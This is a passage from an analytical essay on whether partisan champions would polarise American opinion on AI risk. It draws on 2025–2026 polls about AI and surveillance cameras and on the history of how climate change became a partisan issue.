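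Republican voters were also less hostile to the cameras than these governors. TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reports that Trump said "I like them" and that a Reuters/Ipsos poll found Republicans in favour and most Democrats and independents against. *What the Flock?* (2026), a September survey by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 55% of Republicans were concerned about the cameras, but Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement supported police use by 46% to 40%. These polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether Sanders or Trump changed anyone's mind. Many Republicans may simply like tools that help the police.

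### What neutrality costs

Supporters of Lovely's view think a movement loses attention and allies by staying neutral. The conservative commentator Glenn Beck called the camera network a panopticon, a prison in which one guard can watch everyone. Beck and Sanders can each reach people who would never read a research institute's report. A group that won't appear with anyone partisan loses both audiences, but it could reach both and still treat the parties equally by working with both men.

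Neutrality can also make demands vaguer, because a coalition that must please everyone tends to settle on demands that nobody opposes. In an Arizona poll reported in Blaze News' *This state's citizens now oppose Flock cameras* (2026), 82% of respondents supported independent audits of surveillance companies. But in a national survey by the National Policing Institute, reported in Police1's *Survey*, only a third wanted to end existing plate-reader programmes, while 45% preferred to keep them with new restrictions. A coalition seeking the widest agreement would probably ask for audits. A partisan like Sanders can ask for much more. In October, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a crackdown, as reported in Common Dreams' *Warning US Is 'Moving Toward a Surveillance State,' Sanders and AOC Propose* (2026).

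The better demand depends on how much regulation AI needs, as does the choice between a weaker law that lasts and a strict one that lapses. Broad support for audits doesn't help much if only a freeze would prevent a catastrophe.

### Objections and replies

Critics can say that Lovely's examples mostly concern issues on which the parties had already taken sides, whereas AI advocates need to know what happens when a party first claims an issue. The camera example partly answers this objection, as does a poll on AI itself. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) reports that Trump voters opposed a plan to block state AI laws by 43% to 25% in November 2025, although the White House had signalled support for such a block. However, the institute itself opposes the plan, and 32% of Trump voters were unsure.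 Many of them may not have known what the White House wanted, and they could still follow Trump if he made the issue a loyalty test.

Popularity can also fall once a party owns an issue. Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, found that US parties give the issues they own priority in lawmaking and spending, but don't deliver better results or popular policies on them. A party that owned AI safety might pass a version that voters disliked, such as a costly new agency when they had wanted a few tests. Lovely's supporters can reply that champions in both parties would stop either one from owning the issue, and he wants to fund the right as well. That reply holds only if enough Republicans volunteer, and the Democratic gains in November have made Democratic champions easier to find.

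The objection about unrelated demands has the best evidence. In the Arizona poll, 73% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed the cameras, a gap of 19 points. On sharing the cameras with ICE, 80% of Democrats were opposed and 59% of Republicans were in favour, so the gap in opposition was at least 39 points. In the National Policing Institute's survey, very liberal respondents differed from conservative ones by 71.6 points in their concern that ICE could get the data, the largest gap on any measure. A champion who opposed the cameras mainly because of deportations could lose most of the Republicans who now agree with him.

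Supporters can point out that the cameras' opponents want them gone for different reasons. Progressives object that police have used the cameras to track immigrants and people seeking abortions, and conservatives fear a national gun registry, as WYSO reported. Sanders blames "AI oligarchs", yet he shares the concern with the Republican congressman Thomas Massie. AMAC's *The One Thing Thomas Massie and Bernie Sanders Agree On* describes the two as about as far apart as politicians can be. Such alliances work as long as the bill contains only what both sides want. AI advocates could draft a short bill on testing and offer it to everyone, but they can't stop a champion from adding a tax on billionaires. Lovely's essay doesn't address this problem.

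### What would separate the two views

Both sides expect politicians to be drawn to a popular cause. They disagree about what happens next among the other party's voters and politicians.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of Republicans support mandatory safety tests for powerful AI models, and that Sanders then makes them his main campaign. If Lovely is right, Republican support should still be about 70% six months later, and some Republican officials should copy the idea, as Abbott and DeSantis acted on the cameras. If the nonpartisan view is right, support should fall to perhaps 50%, with most of the loss among Republicans who know that Sanders backs the tests. If support holds but Republican politicians turn against the tests anyway, Lovely would be right about voters but wrong about the pressure he expects them to put on Trump.

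The poll would have to ask about testing or loss of control specifically, because support for action on these could fall while support for regulating AI companies in general held up. It would also have to separate Sanders's effect from Trump's. If Republican support fell only after Trump attacked the tests, advocates could not blame Sanders unless his campaign had provoked the attack.

Sanders and Trump have now taken opposite sides on the cameras, so a pollster could get an early answer by asking Arizona Republicans the August questions again. The new poll would show whether opposition to the cameras has fallen from 54% to below half.

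## Is AI risk already a partisan issue?

Whether a champion would divide the public over AI risk depends partly on how divided it already is. By autumn 2026, among American voters, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the danger severe and to think AI was moving too fast. Yet most voters in both parties wanted humans to keep control of AI, and most wanted the government to regulate it more. The parties' leaders were further apart than their voters, although several prominent Republicans disagreed with Trump.

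### Small gaps in 2025

In a nationally representative poll that political scientists at UMass Amherst ran in April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation (Eichen, Theodoridis et al., 2025). Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" on regulation because party made no significant difference after they controlled for ideology, age, income, education, race and gender. This seems to overstate the agreement, because most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology leaves little for party to explain. The 12-point gap in support for strict regulation still matters to anyone campaigning in a Republican district.

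Two months later the parties gave almost identical answers to a broader question. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults, conducted from 9 to 15 June, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were "more concerned than excited" about the increased use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, by 59% to 46% in 2023, but their concern then fell while Democrats' concern rose. The question covers much more than AI risk, though. A parent who dislikes chatbots in schools would count as concerned even if they had never thought about loss of control.

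Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI but differed in which governments they trusted to regulate it. In a separate Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The figures for the European Union were 33% and 54%, so Democrats trusted the EU more than their own country.

### How precise is a party gap?

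The margin of error in a poll's headline applies to the whole sample. A party gap compares two smaller groups, each with a larger error of its own. In May 2026 the AP-NORC Center (2026), a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 412 Republicans, with a margin of 5.9 points either way, and 486 Democrats, with a margin of 5.8. To find the margin for the gap between them, square both numbers, add them and take the square root:

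√(5.9² + 5.8²) ≈ 8.3 points

If 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats in a poll of this size said they were worried, the true gap could plausibly be anything from Democrats being 15 points more worried to Republicans being slightly more worried. A 16-point gap in the poll would almost certainly reflect a real difference, but the true gap might be as small as 8 points or as large as 24.

Claims that a gap has grown need even more caution, because they compare two uncertain gaps. With two polls of this size, the margin on the change is about 12 points (8.3 multiplied by the square root of 2). A 5-point gap would have to grow to about 17 points before anyone could rule out chance.

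### The same questions a year apart

The best evidence on change comes from two national telephone polls, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and its 2026 poll of the same title. The first reached 1,562 adults from 3 to 7 April 2025, and the second reached 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026. Several questions were worded identically in both, including one on whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI".

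| View | Republicans, 2025 → 2026 | Democrats, 2025 → 2026 | Party gap, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 46% → 52% | 50% → 59% | 4 → 7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 53% → 61% | 60% → 70% | 7 → 9 |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 51% → 61% | 65% → 78% | 14 → 17 |
| Businesses aren't transparent enough about their use of AI | 69% → 67% | 81% → 84% | 12 → 17 |
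| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 57% → 59% | 83% → 88% | 26 → 29 |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | 29% → 35% | 37% → 54% | 8 → 19 |

All six gaps grew, but only the last grew by close to 12 points. The same people answered all six questions, so these increases are weaker evidence of a widening partisan divide than six independent results would be. On a seventh question, about how often people can trust information from AI, the parties differed little in either year.

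Republicans also became more worried on five of the six questions. Where the gap widened, it was mostly because Democrats moved further in the same direction. This is milder polarisation than when a party's supporters turn against a cause, and it leaves advocates with more Republican support than they had a year earlier. But none of the six questions mentions catastrophe or loss of control.

### Danger and pace in autumn 2026

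The autumn polls measured views of AI risk more directly and found party gaps of roughly 16 to 30 points, about as wide as the larger gaps in Quinnipiac's March poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll taken between 18 and 21 September. On 8 October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans in a new AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing "too fast". About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans agreed, according to rounded figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, which suggest a gap of between 20 and 30 points.

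ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October about possible consequences of the growth of AI. Among Democrats, 40% rated human extinction a "high risk", compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

This 16-point gap doesn't show that the divide has doubled since UMass found a 7-point gap in April 2025, because the questions were different. UMass asked whether AI would threaten humanity's future, and a person who says yes might still call the risk moderate. Small changes in wording can have large effects on this subject. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll in September 2026 saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A month later, only 33% in the ABC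 poll saw a high risk of extinction, and it is very unlikely that opinion shifted that much in four weeks.

Wording affects the party gap as well. In March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of 21 points. Adding those who were "somewhat concerned" brings the totals to 89% and 78%, a gap of 11 points. Republicans and Democrats differ more in how worried they are than in whether they are worried, so questions about "high" or "very serious" risks will tend to produce a large gap.

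### Agreement on goals, disagreement on costs

The Los Angeles Times reported that most Democrats and most Republicans in the autumn AP-NORC poll agreed that it is important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. About eight in ten adults called human control extremely or very important. In the ABC poll, 73% of respondents, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted AI rules to put the public interest before innovation (Fox News, 2026).

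Hardly anyone would say they want AI to escape human control, so these results don't show how much people would give up to prevent it. Partisan differences appear when a question brings in other goals. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans gave more importance to economic growth and competition with countries like China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, a gap nearly twice as wide as the one on extinction. Six in ten Democrats told Fox News that the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. An AI treaty would therefore probably divide voters more than domestic testing rules would.

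Poll answers about China depend on how plainly the question says that caution could mean falling behind. In December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). Of 1,000 registered voters polled by the Napolitan News Service (2026) in March 2026, 43% thought it riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation, and 33% thought it riskier to impose strict rules that might let China take the lead. Republicans were, if anything, slightly more likely than Democrats to see limited regulation as the greater risk, by 48% to 42%. But when Politico asked in September whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, opinion was split, and Goddard notes that Trump's voters in particular gave priority to keeping the lead.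 Opponents of a slowdown could therefore appeal to Republicans by arguing that it would put that lead at risk.

Regulation in general is unusual because the gap between the parties is wide, yet majorities of both want more of it. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Georgia, an Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) poll of 1,000 likely voters, conducted from 7 to 15 October, found that 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. A Republican legislator who votes for stricter rules is thus not defying most Republicans.

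### What party leaders said

"AI safety" had become a contested phrase on the right before Trump returned to office. In 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described how Elon Musk and his allies attacked chatbot guardrails against bias and hate speech. They saw these guardrails as "woke" censorship, and Musk wanted AI safety to mean removing them. The dispute was about speech and had little to do with extinction risk, although people used the term "AI safety" for both.

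Trump made his position clear in 2025 by revoking Biden's executive order on AI, as did Vance's speech in Paris, but not all Republicans followed him. Eichen and colleagues recount that 17 Republican governors publicly objected when the party's leaders in Congress tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years, and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The sharpest exchange came in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump, speaking in Ireland on 13 September, blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said, "Whoever wins AI wins." The Pulse of NH reported that he has called the warnings a "hoax" too. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a softer line. He rejected an emergency moratorium and warned against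 rushing into rules that Congress didn't understand, but he asked for a safety summit and said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution".

Democratic leaders agreed that AI was urgent but disagreed on what to do, and Basu calls the party "as conflicted on AI as a party could be". Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called his members together to discuss the issue, and former president Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a top priority. Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to demand documents and testimony.

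Some Republicans sounded closer to these Democrats than to Trump. Josh Hawley was investigating what he called AI's "existential risk". John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally then running for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from the head of Anthropic had convinced him "we must slow down development". Rogers was in a close race, so he may have been responding to Michigan's voters as much as to Anthropic. Even so, Republicans who followed the news that week heard opposite messages from their own side.

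Voters' views of Trump's record suggest his message had limited reach. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identified as MAGA approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Since the MAGA group makes up about six in ten Republicans, roughly two-thirds of the party approved. Yet 54% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of Republicans must have held both views. They either liked Trump's approach without sharing his dislike of rules, or didn't know he disliked rules.

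### Did voters follow their leaders?

Before Trump's September remarks, Democrats and Republicans nearly agreed about the pace of AI. In a poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). In the autumn AP-NORC poll, the Democratic share was slightly higher, but the Republican share was lower, at about 50%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a difference of some 16 points among Republicans. The change also appeared in the party whose leader had argued against slowing down, as a theory of elite cues would predict.

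But the two polls came from different organisations, with different samples and wording. The organisations may also have counted different people as Republicans. In its May poll, AP-NORC grouped independents who lean towards a party with that party's supporters, whereas YouGov reported independents separately, and only 59% of independents said "too quickly". The answer options are less likely to explain the difference. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% chose "not sure" when asked about pace in February, an option AP-NORC doesn't appear to have offered. Leaving it out would move unsure people into the other groups, which could not by itself reduce the share who say "too fast".

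The AP's story doesn't give the dates of the interviews, so some respondents may have answered before Trump spoke in Ireland. Those who answered later had also heard AI executives ask for a slowdown, during a congressional election campaign.

The divide over how serious the danger is began before Trump's remarks in September. In March, the gap in the share of people "very concerned" about AI was already 21 points, close to the 24-point gap that YouGov found over "very serious" risks just after he spoke. His remarks may have extended the divide to the question of pace. His earlier statements could still have contributed to the divide over seriousness, because he had favoured fast development since January 2025.

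Pew Research Center's series goes back furthest, but it doesn't settle the question either. Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, a period in which Trump replaced Biden. Democratic concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president who took the risks seriously enough to order federal oversight. Something other than hostility to Trump must have caused that rise.

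Repeating the same poll questions could answer this much better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans a set of AI questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and reported the results by party. A third round with the same wording would show which party's views had changed since Trump's September remarks, although it couldn't prove that he was the cause.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

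Neither party had most Americans' trust on AI before the midterms. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. The same pollsters had found the two parties roughly level in April. The Los Angeles Times reported an AP-NORC poll in which only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about three in ten in each party said neither was.

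Some Democrats want to change this before the 2028 presidential election. Hart Research surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states from 26 October to 3 November, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Of those surveyed, 91% wanted the party's nominee to have a plan for AI, and 83% wanted the nominee to refuse campaign money from AI companies. A group that supports AI regulation presented the results to Democratic strategists four days after the midterms. Most people who are asked whether a candidate should have a plan will say yes, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how they will vote. It may still encourage candidates to compete over AI, and Republican voters would then hear more about it from Democrats.

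Democrats aren't more worried than Republicans on every AI question. In a poll released after the election, Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research asked voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey about misleading AI-made political content. More than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were very or somewhat concerned, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026). The three states usually vote Democratic, and misleading political content is a very different concern from loss of control, so the result may not apply to Republicans elsewhere or to AI risk.

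### Left and right in other countries

International evidence suggests that people on the left and right don't have to disagree about AI regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Support was strong in every country, and left-right ideology made no significant difference to it.

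The researchers also showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. People on the left and right made similar choices.

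This result pools all seven countries, so a divide in one of them could disappear in the average. Ideology is also different from party, and "left" and "right" mean something different in China than in Germany. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, but that could hide a party split like the one Fox News found, where opposite majorities among Democrats and Republicans produced an almost even national result.

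Still, if ideology matters so little, some of the American gap may come from who is president. Republicans who say the government isn't doing enough about AI are criticising Trump's government, while Democrats are criticising an opponent. Pew Research Center's older figures fit this explanation, since Republicans were the more worried party in 2023, under Biden. A Democratic victory in 2028 could therefore narrow or reverse the gap.

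## How climate change became a partisan issue

The party gap on climate change grew under presidents of both parties, whereas the gap on AI might shrink if a Democrat won the presidency. In 2000, Democrats were 14 percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell Gallup they worried a great deal about climate change. By 2017 the difference was 49 points, according to *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula.

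Researchers disagree about why climate change became a partisan issue. Some blame companies and conservative groups that spread doubt about the science. Others blame cues from politicians, or think conservatives rejected the problem because they disliked the proposed remedies. These explanations could all be partly true, but they lead to different advice for anyone warning the public about a risk.

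### A slow start and a fast decade

While running for president in 1988, the Republican George H. W. Bush promised to act on global warming. He signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes how conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians were already organising against environmentalism in the early 1990s because they saw it as a threat to free-market policies. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders attacked mainstream climate science and promoted a few scientists who rejected it.

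Voters took longer to divide. Democrats and Republicans differed little in their beliefs about climate change before the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, a treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. Senators also agreed that summer, voting 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. The issue then faded, and it came up only briefly in the 2000 presidential campaign, in the second debate, although the Democrat Al Gore called for urgent action and George W. Bush questioned the science.

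The split among voters is easiest to follow from 2001, when Gallup began asking a fuller set of questions every March. McCright and Dunlap analysed ten of these polls, each of 1,000 to 1,060 adults. One question was whether the effects of global warming had already begun.

| Year | Democrats who said "already begun" | Republicans who said "already begun" | Party gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
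| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 points |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 points |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |

Up to 2008 the gap grew mainly because more Democrats became convinced. Their share rose by 15 points, while the Republican share fell by 7. Over the next two years the Republican share fell by another 13 points, so the gap widened even though the Democratic share also fell slightly.

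The Quinnipiac polls on AI somewhat resemble the climate polls from the earlier period. But Republicans, too, were becoming more worried about AI, whereas their belief in global warming had fallen slightly before it fell sharply.

Most of this was not visible in the national average. The share of Americans who thought warming had begun fell only from 54% in 2001 to 50% in 2010, while the gap between the parties more than tripled. McCright and Dunlap found the same pattern on whether humans cause warming, how much people worry about it, and whether they expect it to threaten their way of life. On all four questions, the link between party and opinion grew stronger over the decade, even after they controlled for age, income, education, religion and several other characteristics.

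The gap between the parties was wider among college graduates than among people without a degree. Among graduates, 79% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans thought warming had begun. Among people without a degree, the figures were 59% and 40%. Republicans who said they understood the issue very well were less likely than other Republicans to think warming had begun (37% compared with 44%).

McCright and Dunlap conclude that more information alone was unlikely to persuade conservatives. This fits the theory of elite cues, because people who pay attention to politics hear more from their own side. However, respondents rated their own understanding, and a confident sceptic will naturally claim to understand the subject.

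National policy has since swung back and forth. Trump took the United States out of the Paris climate agreement in his first term, Biden rejoined it, and Trump withdrew again in 2025.

### Organised doubt

The best-known explanation comes from *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. They argue that think tanks, industry groups, politicians and a few contrarian scientists misled the public for decades. They say journalists unwittingly helped by quoting both sides as if they were equally credible.

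Such a campaign almost certainly existed. *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism*, a literature review, traces it to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century. McCright and Dunlap say that oil and coal companies helped fund the think tanks that disputed the science in the 1990s. They also cite research showing that American newspapers described climate science as uncertain more often than newspapers in other developed countries did.

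It is harder to show that the campaign changed voters' minds. Merkley and Stecula searched news coverage from 1984 to 2014 and found climate deniers in at most 25% of articles about climate change. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but they denied the science in only 16% of cases, mostly around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. Stories that emphasised scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% of coverage in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. Merkley and Stecula also read a set of articles themselves and judged that only 8% gave denial equal standing with the scientific consensus or rejected the consensus.

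They think earlier studies overstated the problem. Some counted every mention of uncertainty as denial of the science, even when it referred to real gaps in scientific knowledge, or did the same with opposition to a particular climate policy. Others kept counting companies as deniers after those companies had publicly accepted that humans cause warming.

The timing also fits poorly with Oreskes and Conway's account. Doubt was most common in the news in 1997, when voters barely disagreed, and became rarer as the gap grew. Perhaps the doubt took years to have an effect. A small amount of denial could also be unusually persuasive. One argument in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which accompanies Merkley and Stecula's essay, is that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who adds caveats to everything. The outlets the essay names are newspapers and television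 channels, but many conservatives got their news from talk radio, where hosts such as Rush Limbaugh attacked climate science.

The campaign may also have worked mainly by persuading politicians. Merkley and Stecula accept that it could have had an important influence on Republican officeholders. If a think tank convinced a senator and his voters followed him, a count of deniers in newspapers would not capture the think tank's influence. Organised doubt therefore probably deserves more of the blame than the news counts suggest, but its share can't be calculated from them.

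### Cues from both parties

Voters can take cues from politicians they dislike as well as from those they trust. A Republican who distrusts Democrats may find climate science less believable when a Democrat warns about the climate. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that this backlash made Republicans more sceptical.

Researchers used software to measure how often politicians from each party appeared in climate coverage. The share of stories featuring politicians rose from about a quarter around the time of the Kyoto Protocol to more than half in 2014. Democrats at times appeared in over half of all climate stories, while Republicans appeared less often from 2001 and eventually featured in fewer than 10%. Democrats' messages were also much clearer, with between 90% and 100% supporting climate science or action on climate change since the 1990s. Republican messages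 were mixed, but fewer than 20% cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency.

Gore was the most prominent Democrat by far. In 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and in more than half of those on Fox News.

Even a Democrat citing scientists could send a party cue. In 2015 the Republican senator James Inhofe brought a snowball into the Senate to cast doubt on global warming. The Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse replied that colleagues could believe every major American scientific society "or you can believe the Senator with the snowball", as *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) recounts. Whitehouse was right about the societies, but a Republican who saw the clip would also have seen a Democrat mocking a Republican.

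To see whether such cues affected opinion, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls into a single measure of climate scepticism. It runs quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They then compared it with the news over time. In simplified form, an analysis of this kind estimates the following:

scepticism this quarter = *a* × scepticism last quarter + *b* × Democratic cues last quarter + *c* × Republican cues last quarter + other influences

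A positive *b* means that scepticism tended to rise after Democrats were prominent in the news, allowing for how sceptical people already were and what Republicans said. Merkley and Stecula report that Democratic cues were strongly associated with Republican scepticism and appeared to come before it.

That order makes it less likely that scepticism caused the cues, but something else could have caused both. Democrats talked about the climate most when they were trying to pass climate laws, so Republicans may have been reacting to the proposed laws. The 56 quarters between 2001 and 2014 also provide little data for separating influences that rose and fell together.

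Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Republicans became more sceptical when they saw that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but the parties had already been divided over climate change for years. People may resist the other party's messengers less while the gap is still small, as Guisinger and Saunders found, so the experiment can't show whether Democrats caused the original division.

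Gallup's yearly figures are also hard to explain by Gore's prominence alone. His film reached cinemas in May 2006. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun was 45% in March 2006, 46% in March 2007 and 42% in March 2008, so it changed little while he was most prominent. The big drop came between March 2008 and March 2009. By then the country was in a deep recession, and Barack Obama had just become president after promising to limit emissions.

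Republican politicians also became more hostile to climate science and policy as the Tea Party grew. In Obama's second term, over 40% of their messages rejected one or the other. McCright and Dunlap note that climate scepticism had already become a test of loyalty for Republican candidates in the 2010 elections.

Merkley and Stecula argue that clear signals from Democrats are the most likely explanation for Republican denial. That seems too strong. Their argument depends partly on Democrats having appeared in the news more often, but one clear signal from a voter's own party could outweigh many from the other side. The broader claim that political leaders mattered has better support. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that the amount of political news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about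 climate change, but did not predict their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, the two results should have been more similar.

The parties split over climate change partly because they were moving apart on many subjects, and voters were learning which opinions went with which party. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar party patterns in concern about other environmental problems. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, also connect the climate split to wider polarisation, although Brulle is known for tracing the money behind climate denial.

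### Dislike of the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies, three on environmental problems and one on crime.

In the best-known experiment, people read the same scientific claim about warming but different proposals for dealing with it. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the science when the proposal relied on the free market, compared with 22% when it relied on government regulation. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Troy Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014).

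In a similar experiment on the health effects of pollution, people who believed strongly in free markets again accepted the science more readily when it came with a market-based solution. Solution aversion is not limited to conservatives, since in the crime study supporters of gun control played down a problem when they disliked the proposed solution.

The 33-point difference on climate is large but probably imprecise. If 30 Republicans had read each version, for example, the margin of error on that difference would be about 23 points either way. The experiment measured what people said immediately after reading one proposal. Outside a laboratory, they would have heard about several, and about who supported each. Campbell and Kay say only that dislike of the solutions may partly explain Republican scepticism.

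The history of emissions trading suggests that a market-friendly remedy can still lose Republican support when Democrats propose it. Under this system, the government limits total pollution and companies buy and sell permits to pollute. George H. W. Bush signed a law in 1990 that used it against acid rain, and many conservatives liked it because it let companies find the cheapest way to cut pollution. But when House Democrats passed a bill in 2009 to do the same for greenhouse gases, only eight Republicans voted for it. Republicans also had other reasons to object, because limits on carbon would have affected far more of the economy than the acid rain program did.

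### Attempts to reverse the split

In 2008, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, appeared together in a television advert. They said that they disagreed about many things but agreed that the country had to act on climate change.

The advert seemed to suit a nonpartisan campaign, with a famous messenger from each party and no attack on anyone. But Gore had founded the group that paid for it, so it tied Gingrich to the Democrat whom conservatives most associated with the issue. Republican belief in global warming fell in the next two Gallup polls, though so much else happened in those years that this doesn't prove the advert backfired. When Gingrich ran for president in 2011, his rivals used the advert against him, and he called it the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

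Another attempt came from John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, who had sponsored a Senate bill for emissions trading and campaigned on the policy. For a few months, both presidential candidates supported limits on greenhouse gases. If cues from party leaders were all that mattered, Republican voters should have moved towards McCain's position, or at least stopped moving away from it. But after he lost, the Republicans these voters heard from most were opposing Obama's agenda.

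Politicians who broke with their party on climate after that took a serious risk. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina, proposed a carbon tax that would fund cuts in other taxes. He lost the 2010 Republican primary by a wide margin. Climate wasn't the only reason, since his support for a bank rescue had also angered voters, but other Republicans could easily have taken his defeat as a warning. Inglis later founded a group that promotes free-market climate policy to conservatives.

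In 2017 James Baker and George Shultz, two respected Republican former secretaries of state, proposed a carbon tax that would return all its revenue to the public. The proposal was market-based and had support and money from some large oil companies, but Congress didn't pass it. Neither man still held office, and Republicans in Congress had little to gain by following them.

Democrats eventually tried an approach with fewer rules. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 relied mostly on tax credits for clean energy. No Republican in Congress voted for it, but much of the money went to Republican districts. The subsidies created some Republican defenders, and in 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders to keep some of the credits. This support was too small and came too late to stop the party from cutting many of them back in 2025.

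These attempts used different messengers and proposed different remedies, but all of them came after the parties had begun to divide. They are therefore weak evidence about what the same advert or carbon tax might have done in 1995.

### What communicators could have changed

Scientists and campaigners could not have stopped coal companies from defending their business. They had no control over the recession, the rise of the Tea Party or the wider polarisation of the parties. They also could not have kept Democratic politicians quiet, since politicians had to propose climate laws for Congress to pass them. Journalists decided how often to put Gore on television.

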